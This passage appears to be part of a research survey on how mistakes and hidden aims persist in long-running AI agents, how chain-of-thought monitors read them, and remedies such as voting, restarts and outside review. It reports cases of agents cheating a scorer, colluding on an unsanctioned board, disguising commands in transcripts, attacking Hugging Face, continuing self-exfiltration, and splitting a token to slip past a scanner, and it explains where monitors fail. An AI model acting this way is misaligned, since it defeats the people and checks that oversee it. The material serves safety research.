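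This is consistent with the second model, Qwen3-235B, reusing a justification from the first model's reasoning. But the simulation sends messages praising the change once an agent has drifted, and Qwen3-235B could have got the idea from those messages instead.

*AM-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for misconduct by agents, borrows the term "rationalization" from the fraud triangle, a theory of why people commit fraud. People rationalize when they reconcile their conduct with their view of themselves, often by minimizing the harm, blaming others or appealing to a higher purpose. *AM-Bench* uses the broader term "reasoning" for agents because they sometimes act without any apparent understanding of the situation. An agent that never recognized a choice as questionable has nothing to rationalize, but its later steps can still build on that choice.

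Giving a model a reason for misconduct can make it misbehave more often. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026) compared models' behavior with and without a rationalization. In one comparison, the average rate at which they distorted information rose from 1.2% to 24.8%. The rate rose in 18 of the 35 combinations tested and fell in none. The experimenters supplied the rationalization, so the result doesn't show that a model will reuse its own rationalizations at later steps.

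*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* tests whether models continue misconduct already in their history. The researchers used 500 invented records in which agents did things like sabotage research or copy a model's weights without permission. They cut each record off late in the misconduct, presented it to a model as its own past work, and had another model judge the first model's next response.

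| Model | Responses that did not continue the misconduct |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | About 94% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | About 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About 76% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | About 58% |

Newer models generally did better, and release date predicted results better than size did. However, most models acknowledged the earlier misconduct in fewer than 10% of responses. Claude Opus 4.5 did so most often, in about 48%. If a model returns to its task without mentioning the misconduct, the user is left unaware of what happened, but the model may no longer have the earlier aim.

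As with planted errors, these figures may overstate how well models would resist continuing their own misconduct. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 afterwards whether it had written the earlier messages, it correctly said no in 88% of cases. The test also left both the earlier actions and any reasoning in the record, so it cannot show which of them led some models to continue the misconduct.

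The researchers compare their test with an earlier finding about Claude Opus 4. Anthropic reported in 2025 that once this model believed it had begun an attempt to copy itself off the company's servers, it would generally continue. Anthropic interpreted this as the model deferring too much to its user, which in these cases was "a past instance of itself". On that reading, the model treated the record of its past conduct as an instruction, so it could continue without a lasting wish to escape.

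### Shared aims in the OpenAI incident

Agents can also adopt goals from text that other agents wrote. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

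Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were already looking for a way to cheat when they found the message board. The board did not create that aim, but it gave them specific plans and a division of labour. One agent passed its notes to another agent with the same task, and the second agent then assigned work to many others.

The agents quickly found a way to generate correct answers without solving the tasks, but they believed the automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained that way. This false belief shaped much of their work. METR understands that OpenAI had not set up such a check. The agents spent days looking for ways around it, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. Some agents joined the attack even though they recognized in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned task.

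Deleting one agent's reasoning would not have removed these plans, because the agent could have read them again on the board. The board resembles the misleading comment in the sales agent's code in this way. The records cover only what happened with the board in place, so they can't show how many agents would have attacked Hugging Face without it.

The agents tried to conceal their cheating from the scorer. They developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another, and they tried to alter records of their actions. But Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reported in a summary published under the same title that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". A typical example of the most serious cases was a malicious code change submitted to a repository with a misleading description. The incident is therefore strong evidence that aims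 can spread through shared text, but weaker evidence that agents carried forward goals they meant to hide from people.

### Deception and hidden goals

Experiments that gave models a reason to deceive provide stronger evidence of concealment. According to Arike and colleagues, the evaluation organization Apollo Research showed in 2024 that leading models could covertly pursue a strong goal given in their context, and could also hide their capabilities and objectives.

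In such a test, the prompt supplies the goal and remains after the model's reasoning is deleted, so the model can work out the same deception again. If a user asks follow-up questions, the context also contains the model's earlier answers. A model that has told the user something false may repeat it to stay consistent, as in the snowballing experiments, even without the reasoning that led to the lie. Deception that continues over several turns therefore does not show that stored reasoning is sustaining it.

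Other goals may come from training. Arike and colleagues cite experiments from 2024 in which models sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values, although no prompt had instructed them to. If the weights produce such a goal, deleting old reasoning shouldn't remove it.

Stored reasoning could still help the model pursue that goal by preserving details of its plan, such as which file to change later or what it has already told the user. Without them, the model might pursue the same goal but make slower progress or contradict itself. The deletion test should therefore measure both whether the model tries to reach the goal and how far it gets.

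None of these studies tests whether stored reasoning alone carries a hidden goal forward. The trading experiments changed or transferred whole histories, and the drifting agents in the 2025 study stated their new goals openly. Okcu and colleagues changed only the reasoning, but they studied single moves with no concealment. The records of misconduct in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* combined reasoning with actions.

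To isolate the effect, researchers would need runs in which a model had adopted an aim that appeared in its reasoning but not in its instructions or visible messages. As in the proposed experiment on early errors, they would continue each run with all of its reasoning, with none of it, and with only the reasoning unrelated to the aim deleted. They would then measure whether the model pursued the aim, disclosed it when asked, and could still do its ordinary work.

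When a provider encrypts the reasoning, outsiders can test only what happens without it. The full experiment requires an open model or the provider's cooperation.

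## Monitoring written reasoning over long tasks

The proposed experiments on early errors and hidden aims both require reading an agent's reasoning. Developers already do this to supervise agents as they work. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a person or another model (the monitor) reads reasoning traces to detect errors or misconduct. A monitoring model typically receives the agent's task, instructions on what to look for, and some or all of the transcript. It returns a verdict or a suspicion score, and a high score can alert a person or stop the agent.

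METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) describes a test of how well monitors detect hidden side tasks. An agent receives a main task and a side task that it should carry out discreetly. The monitor reads the transcript and the main task, but not the prompt that assigned the side task. METR warned that it used few tasks and did not try to get the best performance from either the agents or the monitors.

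### Why hard tasks leave a written trail

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) argues that models have to write out their reasoning when a task is hard enough, which gives supervisors something to read. In a transformer, each token goes through a fixed stack of layers, and a result from one layer can reach later tokens only at higher layers. A long chain of dependent operations therefore reaches the top of the stack before it is complete. To continue it, the model has to write a token, which enters again at the bottom.

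Suppose a task needs D operations that must follow one another, and each of the L layers can perform one. The model then has to pass intermediate results through text at least

⌈D / L⌉ − 1

times. With 1,000 operations and 100 layers, that is nine times. Real traces are much longer, because a single token can carry only a little of the intermediate result.

The argument applies to misconduct that requires a lot of reasoning. If the sales agent wanted to alter hundreds of daily totals without leaving an obvious pattern, it would probably have to calculate in writing. But it needs almost no calculation to guess that the exchange rate is at fault and multiply all the European totals by one number, so the trace may not show the weak step behind an early mistake.

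### Monitorability and faithfulness

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) uses a December 2025 definition of monitorability, "the degree to which we can identify particular aspects of a model's actions". Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects what determined the output. If the sales agent writes that it is switching off a data check because the check is out of date, when the real cause is that the check keeps failing, the trace is unfaithful. But it still shows a monitor that the agent is about to switch off the check. A faithful trace in unreadable shorthand would be less useful to the monitor.

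Some unfaithful traces contain very little that a monitor could detect. In the experiments by Macar and colleagues described earlier, models reached a hinted answer without mentioning the hint. The hint's influence was spread over many small choices, so a monitor looking for one suspicious sentence would have found none.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having a language model grade traces for legibility (whether a reader can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the trace contains the reasoning needed to reach the output). This takes few resources, but a fluent argument that the agent made up after reaching its output could score well on both.

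*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) separates three causes of failure. The trace may lack the information needed to predict what the model will do, it may contain the information in a form that readers can't understand, or the monitor may misjudge a trace that is perfectly clear. Information theory gives a measure of the first. If Y is the model's behaviour, R its new reasoning and C its context, the information that the reasoning adds is

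I(R; Y | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, R)

where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. Suppose an agent tampers with the figures in half of all runs that start from a certain context. That is one bit of uncertainty. If reading the trace lets a monitor predict the tampering with 90% confidence either way, 0.47 bits remain, so the trace supplied 0.53.

In their summary of the same research, Bakker and Anwar describe a training stage that rewards models for traces that are informative, in this sense, about their output. It needs no monitor, so the model gets no practice evading one. The researchers first made three models' traces less informative. After the training stage, monitorability improved in all three, and traces and outputs became more consistent with each other. The researchers don't yet know how well the gains survive further training.

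The formula also shows why persisted reasoning complicates monitoring. At step 150 of a run, C already contains the reasoning from step 3. If that reasoning determines what the agent does next, the new trace may add almost nothing, and a monitor that reads only the new trace misses the earlier reasoning that explains the action.

### Old reasoning and the monitor's window

A provider can log each reasoning trace as the model writes it, whether or not the agent receives it again. Persisting the reasoning makes that log more useful. If the agent had r3 in its context at step 150, an investigator who reads r3 is reading part of what the model worked from, and can follow a late edit back to the argument behind it. The agent can carry a conclusion forward only through its context and the things it has changed, and a provider can log both.

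Persistent reasoning can give a monitor fewer chances to catch an improper plan, because the agent no longer has to repeat it. An agent that loses its reasoning after every step must write the plan out again whenever it needs it, unless the plan survives in a file or a message. Suppose a monitor has a 30% chance of catching an improper plan each time the agent states it. If the agent states it ten times and the chances are independent, the monitor has a 97% chance (1 − 0.7^10) of catching it at least once. The need to restate plans follows from how the context works, but these figures don't show how often real agents do so under each policy.

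The sales agent shows what a monitor's window, the stretch of transcript it reads, does to its verdict. Suppose that at step 150 the agent scales the European totals down until they match the payment records. In one version of the story, it still honestly believes the exchange-rate theory. In the other, it decided at step 3 to make the totals match whatever the cause, and has not mentioned this since. One monitor can read the latest 10 steps and another up to 200:

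| | Window of 10 steps | Window of 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | A correction that agrees with the comment in the code | The untested argument at step 3 and the repeated order number at step 40 |
| Undeclared aim | A correction with an ordinary explanation | The decision at step 3 |
| Text to read, at 2,000 tokens per step | 20,000 tokens | 300,000 tokens |

A monitor with a short window could instead check each block of ten steps as the agent works. It would have one chance to catch the undeclared aim, when it read step 3. It would be unlikely to catch the honest mistake, because the exchange-rate theory was plausible when the agent wrote it and the evidence against it arrived 37 steps later, in a different block.

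Checking block by block also produces more false alarms. A run of 200 steps has 20 blocks. If the monitor wrongly flags 5% of sound blocks, and these errors are independent, it will flag 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, of sound runs. To flag only 5% of sound runs, it could flag only about one sound block in 400, and a threshold high enough to achieve that would miss more real problems.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and reassembled them when the program ran, so the scanner never processed the whole token. The model wrote openly, in both its reasoning and its comments to the user, that it was getting around the scanner, but the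 scanner examined only one action at a time.

### How monitors perform on long transcripts

Monitors read long transcripts less reliably than short ones, so giving a monitor the whole transcript doesn't solve the problem. In *Classifier Context Rot*, Martin and Roger (2026) gave monitors transcripts in which a coding agent takes a subtly dangerous action. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 missed the action 2 to 30 times more often when it came after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity than when it appeared on its own. At those rates, a monitor that missed 2% of such actions in isolation would miss between 4% and 60% of them late in a long run. Transcripts of coding agents often exceed 500,000 tokens, while earlier monitoring benchmarks rarely went beyond 100,000, so published catch rates may overstate how well monitors perform on long tasks.

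According to *Classifier Context Rot*, monitors did worst when the dangerous action was in the middle of the transcript. Letting the monitor reason for longer usually helped, though GPT-5.4 did not improve in one test and Opus 4.6 didn't use the extra allowance. Periodically reminding the monitor of its task also recovered some of the lost performance.

These tests probably understate how hard the sales case is to monitor. A dangerous command is wrong by itself, but the repeated order number at step 40 matters only to a reader who remembers the argument at step 3. *TRACE* (2026) lists similar patterns in long transcripts, where the evidence may be sparse, arrive late, or consist of pieces that mean something only together. A monitor therefore has to remember and combine weak signals as well as spot individual bad steps.

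Long transcripts can also make monitors too suspicious. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, lengthened the transcripts of agents making bank transfers. They measured the suspicion gap,

gap = mean score of malicious runs − mean score of benign runs

Beyond 30,000 tokens, standard monitors scored benign runs higher than malicious ones. Moving the alarm threshold can't fix this, because any threshold low enough to catch most malicious runs would also flag most benign ones. The lengthened transcripts were synthetic and came from a single task, so 30,000 tokens is not a general limit. *Paranoid Monitors* proposes a two-stage method in which the monitor works from a ledger instead of judging everything at once.

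Giving a monitor more text can lower its accuracy, even when the text is relevant. Arike, Moreno and colleagues, in *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?*, found that monitors often did better when they saw less of the agent's reasoning and actions. This doesn't justify the ten-step window, which drops text by age. The window loses the decisive argument at step 3 because it is old, though most of the 140 steps after it matter less.

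A monitor could instead keep its own notes on what matters. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, cites an experiment in which an attacker spread malicious code over several pull requests (proposed code changes). Monitors that read more of the accumulated history did substantially worse than one that tracked suspicious links between the changes. Adding the monitor that tracked links to a group of monitors cut, from 93% to 47%, the share of gradual attacks that went undetected.

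The best results come from transcripts that human reviewers have already labelled. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) tested how well five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, could find misconduct in METR's records of agents at work. At a threshold that flagged 5% of innocent runs, the strongest auditors caught nearly all reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a higher score, and about 80% of sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. The sandbagging was mostly artificial, because experimenters had told the agents to underperform and then edited the instruction out of the reasoning.

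Even at those rates, people would have to check many false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 runs involve sandbagging, the auditor flags 80 of them along with 495 runs without sandbagging, so about one alert in seven is correct. Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors are useful for estimating how common misconduct is, but not for catching nearly every case.

### Monitors that accept the agent's account

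A monitor that reads a long, coherent justification may come to accept it. When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, it used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. These reviewers would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript they were reading.

One transcript came from the agent that had submitted a malicious code change with an innocuous description. The AI reviewer's report did not make clear that the submission was malicious and deceptive. METR had a second reviewer look at the case, and that reviewer judged that the first report might have been too harsh because other agents on the message board had approved the change. METR found no sign that either reviewer was lying. Both reviewers ran on one of the models involved in the attack, so a shared outlook may have contributed to their judgments. The investigation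 had no comparison group, and METR got somewhat better results by changing its prompts.

The danger is greater with a mistaken agent than with a malicious one. By step 150, the sales transcript contains dozens of passages that treat the exchange rate as the established cause. A monitor that reads them sees the same evidence as the agent, in the same order and with the same interpretation. This may also explain why the Pokémon agent's reviewer contributed to the agent's fixations.

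Xu's main experiments suggest that monitors often fail to apply knowledge they have. Nine models judged whether an assistant's reply had leaked another customer's data. In the easiest version, the leaked value was of the wrong type, such as a blood group where an address should be. A 20-line program caught every case, but the models scored about 60%, where guessing would give 50%. When Xu told them to check that the value was the right type for its field, the average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. An instruction to find the test that ruled out other causes might similarly help a monitor for the sales agent, although Xu's examples were much shorter than an agent's run.

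No instruction helps when the answer isn't in the transcript. Xu considers properties that only a comparison of two runs can reveal, for example whether a model behaves differently when it believes that nobody is watching. Let P₀ be the distribution of transcripts from innocent runs and P₁ the distribution from guilty ones. If a monitor sees one transcript, its accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of run, is at most

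½ + ½ · TV(P₀, P₁)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. At 0, the best possible monitor does no better than a coin toss.

To determine whether stored reasoning caused a later action, the deletion test compares runs with and without the reasoning. Asking a monitor to imagine the second run doesn't help. In Xu's leak test, monitors that imagined it scored 50.4%, while monitors given the result of a real second run and a rule for comparing the two scored 90.0%.

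### What OpenAI monitors and what outsiders can read

After incidents such as the split token, OpenAI paused internal use of its long-running model and built a monitor that reviews the whole run as it develops. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the model may continue. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. One missed command would have killed every process the model had permission to stop if it had not timed out first. OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well in long runs, and trained the model to remember them better.

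OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the layers of the company's current internal monitoring system. Layer 0 consists of activation probes, which are small classifiers applied to the numbers inside the model. The next layers are a model that reviews the agent's work, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation, followed by a human response. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits its current internal traffic, and has people try to defeat the monitors. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) reported several previously unknown weaknesses in the system as it stood in July.

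Outsiders can't tell how well such systems work. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (2026) points out that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag invented attack transcripts, but not how many of those reach a human reviewer after later filters. OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged, but if employees notice only the obvious cases, this doesn't show whether the monitor catches subtler ones.

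Companies that run agents on closed models can monitor less than the provider can, because the provider encrypts the reasoning. The companies' monitors receive the agent's actions, the results and perhaps another model's summary of the reasoning. In the sales example, such a monitor would receive the edit to the conversion file and the comment, but probably not the remark that duplicate orders remained possible. It could still detect the repeated order number at step 40, because that appeared in a tool result.

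Compaction removes more of the record. A monitor that reads the agent's live context afterward sees "Cause: currency conversion (fixed)" and none of the history. An operator can avoid this by keeping a complete log outside the agent and giving it to the monitor, but if the reasoning in the log is encrypted, only the provider can read that part.

### Newer models reveal less

Monitoring written reasoning assumes that the traces contain useful information, and recent models have weakened that assumption. The system card for GPT-6 Astra, which The Stack quotes, reports a substantial decrease in monitorability compared with earlier models. It also reports that Astra's full-context monitorability was well below GPT-5.6 Sol's at most output lengths. Astra probably isn't harder to monitor only because it writes less, since the gap would then largely disappear between outputs of equal length.

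OpenAI puts more weight on the model's own behaviour than on monitoring. The system card, as quoted in the essay *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026), describes alignment as the main way to avoid harm, and monitoring as a source of visibility and an additional layer of protection. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misconduct as Sol. This could mean that Astra misbehaved less, that its misconduct was less visible, or both. To the extent that the flags depended on written reasoning, the drop in monitorability makes the result harder to interpret. At the launch, the AI newsletter Transformer reported that Tomek Korbak, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, had said that monitorability "has no good substitute now".

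OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* found in March 2026 that leading models had little ability to shape their reasoning on demand, which makes it harder for them to keep incriminating thoughts out of it. By November, however, OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can each increase this control.

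The same November study found that base models that are better at predicting text can also do more without writing down their reasoning. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link with text prediction and urges all leading developers to publish their own figures. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) notes that Korbak and colleagues (2025) asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability, and that the EU's code of practice calls for this in a report to the EU's AI Office.

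When an agent's reasoning persists across steps, a less detailed trace leaves the monitor less to read at the step where the agent forms a conclusion. It also leaves the agent a less complete record to reread if that conclusion later looks doubtful.

### Reasoning carried in internal vectors

Part of the debate about Astra concerns its architecture. According to draganover, press reports describe it as a looped transformer, which sends its internal vectors (long lists of numbers) through the same layers several times before it writes a token. OpenAI calls this recurrent depth. In the earlier formula, four loops make 100 layers count as 400, so the task with 1,000 dependent operations has to pass through text at least twice instead of nine times.

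OpenAI maintains that recurrent depth explains little or none of Astra's lost monitorability, but *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) questions this. OpenAI's November study is consistent with either view, because better text prediction and some architectural changes both improved reasoning without a written trace. To settle the question, someone would have to train two models that differ only in whether they have loops, then compare how well monitors can read their reasoning.

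A looped model can do more between one token and the next, but what it passes from step to step can still be text. Other designs, known as latent reasoning, feed a vector back into the model in place of a written token. If an agent carried such a vector h from one step to the next, its action would depend on both:

a_t ~ p_θ( · | C_t, h_t )

Two runs with identical transcripts could then behave differently, and no reader of the transcripts could tell why. The vector could also hold far more information than the text it replaced. One token from a vocabulary of 200,000 carries at most 18 bits, while a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold 65,536 bits, although a model would not use all of that capacity.

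Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that this type of reasoning would limit what supervisors can see. Researchers would also be unable to use most of the methods in the studies described so far. They could still delete the whole vector and measure what changed, but they could not remove one sentence, swap in a wrong total or count expressions of doubt. An operator who found the duplicate orders could add a correction to the context but would not know whether the vector still encoded the exchange-rate theory.

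Probes can read some of what a vector contains, but each probe detects only what its makers trained it to detect. A probe for deception might catch the sales agent that secretly set out to make the totals match, but it probably wouldn't flag the agent that honestly blamed the exchange rate.

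## Ways to stop an early mistake from spreading

Spotting a mistake is useful only if something then keeps the agent from building on it. Developers can change what the model reads at its next step, check what it produces, or train it to recover. In the two-state model, most of these remedies are meant to raise r, the chance at each step that the agent corrects a mistake. They all require extra computing, repeat work or lose information.

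### Voting among several attempts

The simplest remedy is to have the model answer the same question several times and take the most common final answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampling 40 chains of thought for each question. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 74.4% for Google's PaLM-540B, but only from 4.1% to 7.3% for UL2-20B, a much weaker model. Voting rarely selects the correct answer when few of the model's samples reach it.

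Suppose a question has two possible answers, the number of samples N is odd, and each sample is independently right with probability p. The chance that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(N, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(N − k), summed over k from (N + 1)/2 to N

If each of 11 samples has a 0.6 probability of being right, the majority is right about 75% of the time. If all 11 continue from the same mistaken opening and each has only a 0.2 probability of being right, the majority is right about 1% of the time. Voting is then worse than using a single continuation, which would be right 20% of the time. With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with fewer than half of the votes, but only if the wrong votes are split among several answers.

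The samples therefore have to branch before the error. *Well Begun, Half Done* (2025) found that making a model continue from the first 15% of a wrong response cut accuracy on AIME problems by up to 27.5%. *ParaThinker* (2025) gave a 1.5B-parameter model wrong openings of up to 1,600 tokens and found that accuracy, averaged over 16 continuations of each, fell as the openings got longer.

Nobody knows in advance whether an opening is mistaken. Suppose a third of openings are, and that a run succeeds 20% of the time after a mistaken opening and 80% of the time after a sound one. A single run then succeeds 60% of the time. A majority vote among eleven runs that each write their own opening succeeds 75% of the time, and adding more runs would bring this close to 100%. If the eleven runs all continue from one shared opening, the vote succeeds only 66% of the time, and adding more runs cannot raise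 that above 67%, because a third of the time they all start from a mistake.

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a general formula. If ρ is the average correlation between two votes, the share of right votes has variance

p(1 − p)/N · (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

This is the variance of the average of N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent votes. In the example with the shared opening, ρ is 1/3, so 11 votes are equivalent to about 2.5 independent ones, and adding more votes can't raise that number above 3.

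Using different models doesn't make the votes independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Weak models' votes counted as much as strong models' votes, which probably explains part of the shortfall.

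Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, analysed 174,384 yes-or-no votes by 28 models. In their mathematical model, shared errors keep the error rate above zero however many voters are added. They lowered their measure of loss from 60.25 under simple majority to 52.50 by setting the number of votes required for approval according to how harmful each kind of mistake is.

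Even when the right answer is among the samples, a vote may not select it. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) tested gpt-oss-120b on 50 olympiad-level problems, with eight attempts at each. The best run solved 42 by voting, while the competition's organizers estimated that 20 attempts would include a right answer for about 45.5. Part of that gap comes from having 20 attempts instead of eight. Prompting the model to use a different strategy in each attempt did not reliably help, because the alternative strategies were weaker.

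*Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* tested having parallel reasoning chains exchange summaries of at most 256 tokens at regular intervals. Each chain receives summaries from some of the others. For a distilled 14B model, this cut the loss caused by a bad opening from 19.9 points to 7.8. QwQ-32B gained nearly 5 points on average across four benchmarks without writing many more tokens. The exchange generally helped more when some of the summaries a chain received were unlike its own.

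Running an agent 11 times costs about 11 times as much as running it once, and each run needs its own copy of the files. Voting also requires comparable answers, and two different code edits may both be right. The sales agent could instead vote on the cause of the error before editing anything. But every sample would start from the same comparison with the payment records, which points to European orders and so makes the exchange rate seem to be the cause. The votes would share that bias even if each sample reasoned afresh.

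### Restarting from the facts

A restart uses less compute than a vote because it replaces one run instead of running the task several times. The program gives the model the original task and the facts gathered so far, but leaves out the old conclusions. In Laban and Hayashi's tests, GPT-4o scored about 14 points higher when it got all the facts in a fresh conversation than when it got the same facts at the end of the old one.

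Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, trained a model to decide for itself when to restart. One copy of the model plans and gives instructions, and another carries them out. The second copy can write a special marker that discards all its earlier responses, after which it rereads the instructions and begins again. To decide whether a restart deserves a reward, the researchers calculate

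Δ = log π(y | h without the earlier responses) − log π(y | h)

where y is the final response and h is the history. The restart earns a reward if discarding the old responses makes a right answer more probable or a wrong one less probable, and a penalty in the opposite cases.

The researchers also trained a 7B model with everything except the restarts. Restarts added between 1.3 and 5 percentage points on four sets of mathematics problems. On AIME, the 3.3-point gain was one problem out of 30. Just telling an earlier version of the system that it could discard old responses raised its score by about 8% on two benchmarks. Neither test involved files or other lasting effects. A restart also keeps the planner's instructions, so it cannot remove a mistake in them.

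Restarting is only useful if it happens more often after mistakes than after sound work. Take the earlier example, in which a third of openings are mistaken, and suppose a restarted run succeeds 60% of the time, like any new one. If the agent restarts a share d of the mistaken runs and a share f of the sound ones, its overall success rate is

0.6 + 0.133 · (d − f)

Restarting every run, or a random half of them, does not improve the success rate. Restarting half of the runs that contain an early mistake and a tenth of those that don't raises it to about 65%.

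What the program carries over to the new run also matters. For the sales agent, the program should copy the analyst's request, the comparison with the payment records and the list of orders word for word, because if the agent summarized them, it might again leave out the repeated order number. The program should also undo the edit to the conversion file or tell the restarted agent about it. Otherwise the agent may open the file and find the old theory in the comment. A restart also loses any record of which other explanations the agent has already ruled out, so the agent may spend time on them again.

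### Review without the earlier reasoning

An agent that trusts its wrong conclusion has no reason to restart, so a check has to come from outside the agent. One option is a reviewer that receives the work without the reasoning behind it. This reviewer looks for ordinary errors, unlike the monitors that look for misconduct.

In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested whether a fresh session is enough to help a model catch errors in its own work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), and Song planted five errors in each. The same model then reviewed them, either in the original conversation or in a new one that contained only the finished work. Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that were correct.

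The fresh session scored 28.6%, compared with 27.1% for a single review in the original conversation, a difference that could be due to chance. A second review in the original conversation scored only 21.7%, significantly worse than the fresh session. The first version of Song's paper also reported a clear advantage over the single review, but Song withdrew that result after finding that one run's records could not be verified.

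This comparison may understate how much a fresh session helps an agent. Song planted the errors in finished work, so the original conversation contained no argument for them, whereas the sales agent's history contains a theory that supports its mistake.

A different model may notice different errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) gave the same 30 pieces to GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models. One review by Claude in a fresh session plus one by another model found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. The lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

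Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared many more pairings, using 37 open models on nine benchmarks. They measured how much accuracy would improve if a model kept producing answers until a reviewer accepted one:

gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and its reviewer accepts 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. Then 73% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 13 points. If the reviewer accepts 80% of wrong answers, the gain shrinks to 3 points.

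Models gained least from reviewing their own answers and most from reviews by a model of another family. The more a reviewer's own solutions resembled those of the model it reviewed, the more wrong answers it accepted. Training for reasoning made models worse at reviewing their own work but better at reviewing other families' work. One likely reason is that these models already check their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' answers and 73% of the DeepSeek models', but in only 1% to 2% of answers by older families.

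A less resource-intensive option is to keep the old reasoning but present it as someone else's. In two small models, Tsui found a pattern of internal activations that differs depending on whether an error is in the user's message or the model's own answer. Shifting the activations towards the pattern for a user's error made the models correct more of their own errors. Tsui suggests that passing one agent's output to another could have a similar effect.

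Relabelling also has limits. Reasoning models have little or no blind spot to remove, and a developer can't relabel encrypted reasoning. Relabelling could also make a model too quick to give up a right answer, as Gemma was when it was given disagreement and couldn't see its own first choice.

### Self-correction and outside checks

Asking a model to find its own mistakes takes even fewer resources, but the early results were poor. According to Song, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) showed that models could not correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying sometimes made their answers worse.

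Later models recover from early mistakes better because training has taught them to reconsider as they write. In Tsui's tests with planted errors, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 reached the right answer 90.8% of the time, compared with 56.7% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacks reasoning training.

Whether thinking models recover from failures more often than ordinary instruction-following models depends on the task. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that thinking models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often on some tasks that reward step-by-step calculation, though their recovery rate on one set of visual puzzles was still only 23%. On LogiQA2, a test of logical reading, the ordinary models recovered more often and scored higher overall.

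Self-correction also cannot supply a fact that is missing from the context, but an outside check can, such as a test, a database query or a comparison with an independent record. After editing the conversion file, the sales agent received only a message that the file had saved. If it had rerun the report for the previous day, the report would have shown a total that was still 4% too high.

In the two-state model, regular checks could reduce the share of runs in a mistaken state. With e = 0.01 and r = 0.02, that share is about 33% in the long run without checks. If the program runs a check every 10 steps that leads the agent to correct 60% of the mistakes present, the share eventually cycles between about 12% just before each check and 5% just after it.

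Corrective notes helped models recover in Pakhomov and colleagues' planning task, and reminders of the true count helped them recover in Serval's ledger. In both cases, however, the researchers supplied the right value.

Having the program run the check is safer than prompting the agent to do it. Sinha and colleagues instructed the model to verify each total, but this brought little lasting benefit, and the science agents often gathered evidence without using it. The program can prevent the agent from continuing until the check passes.

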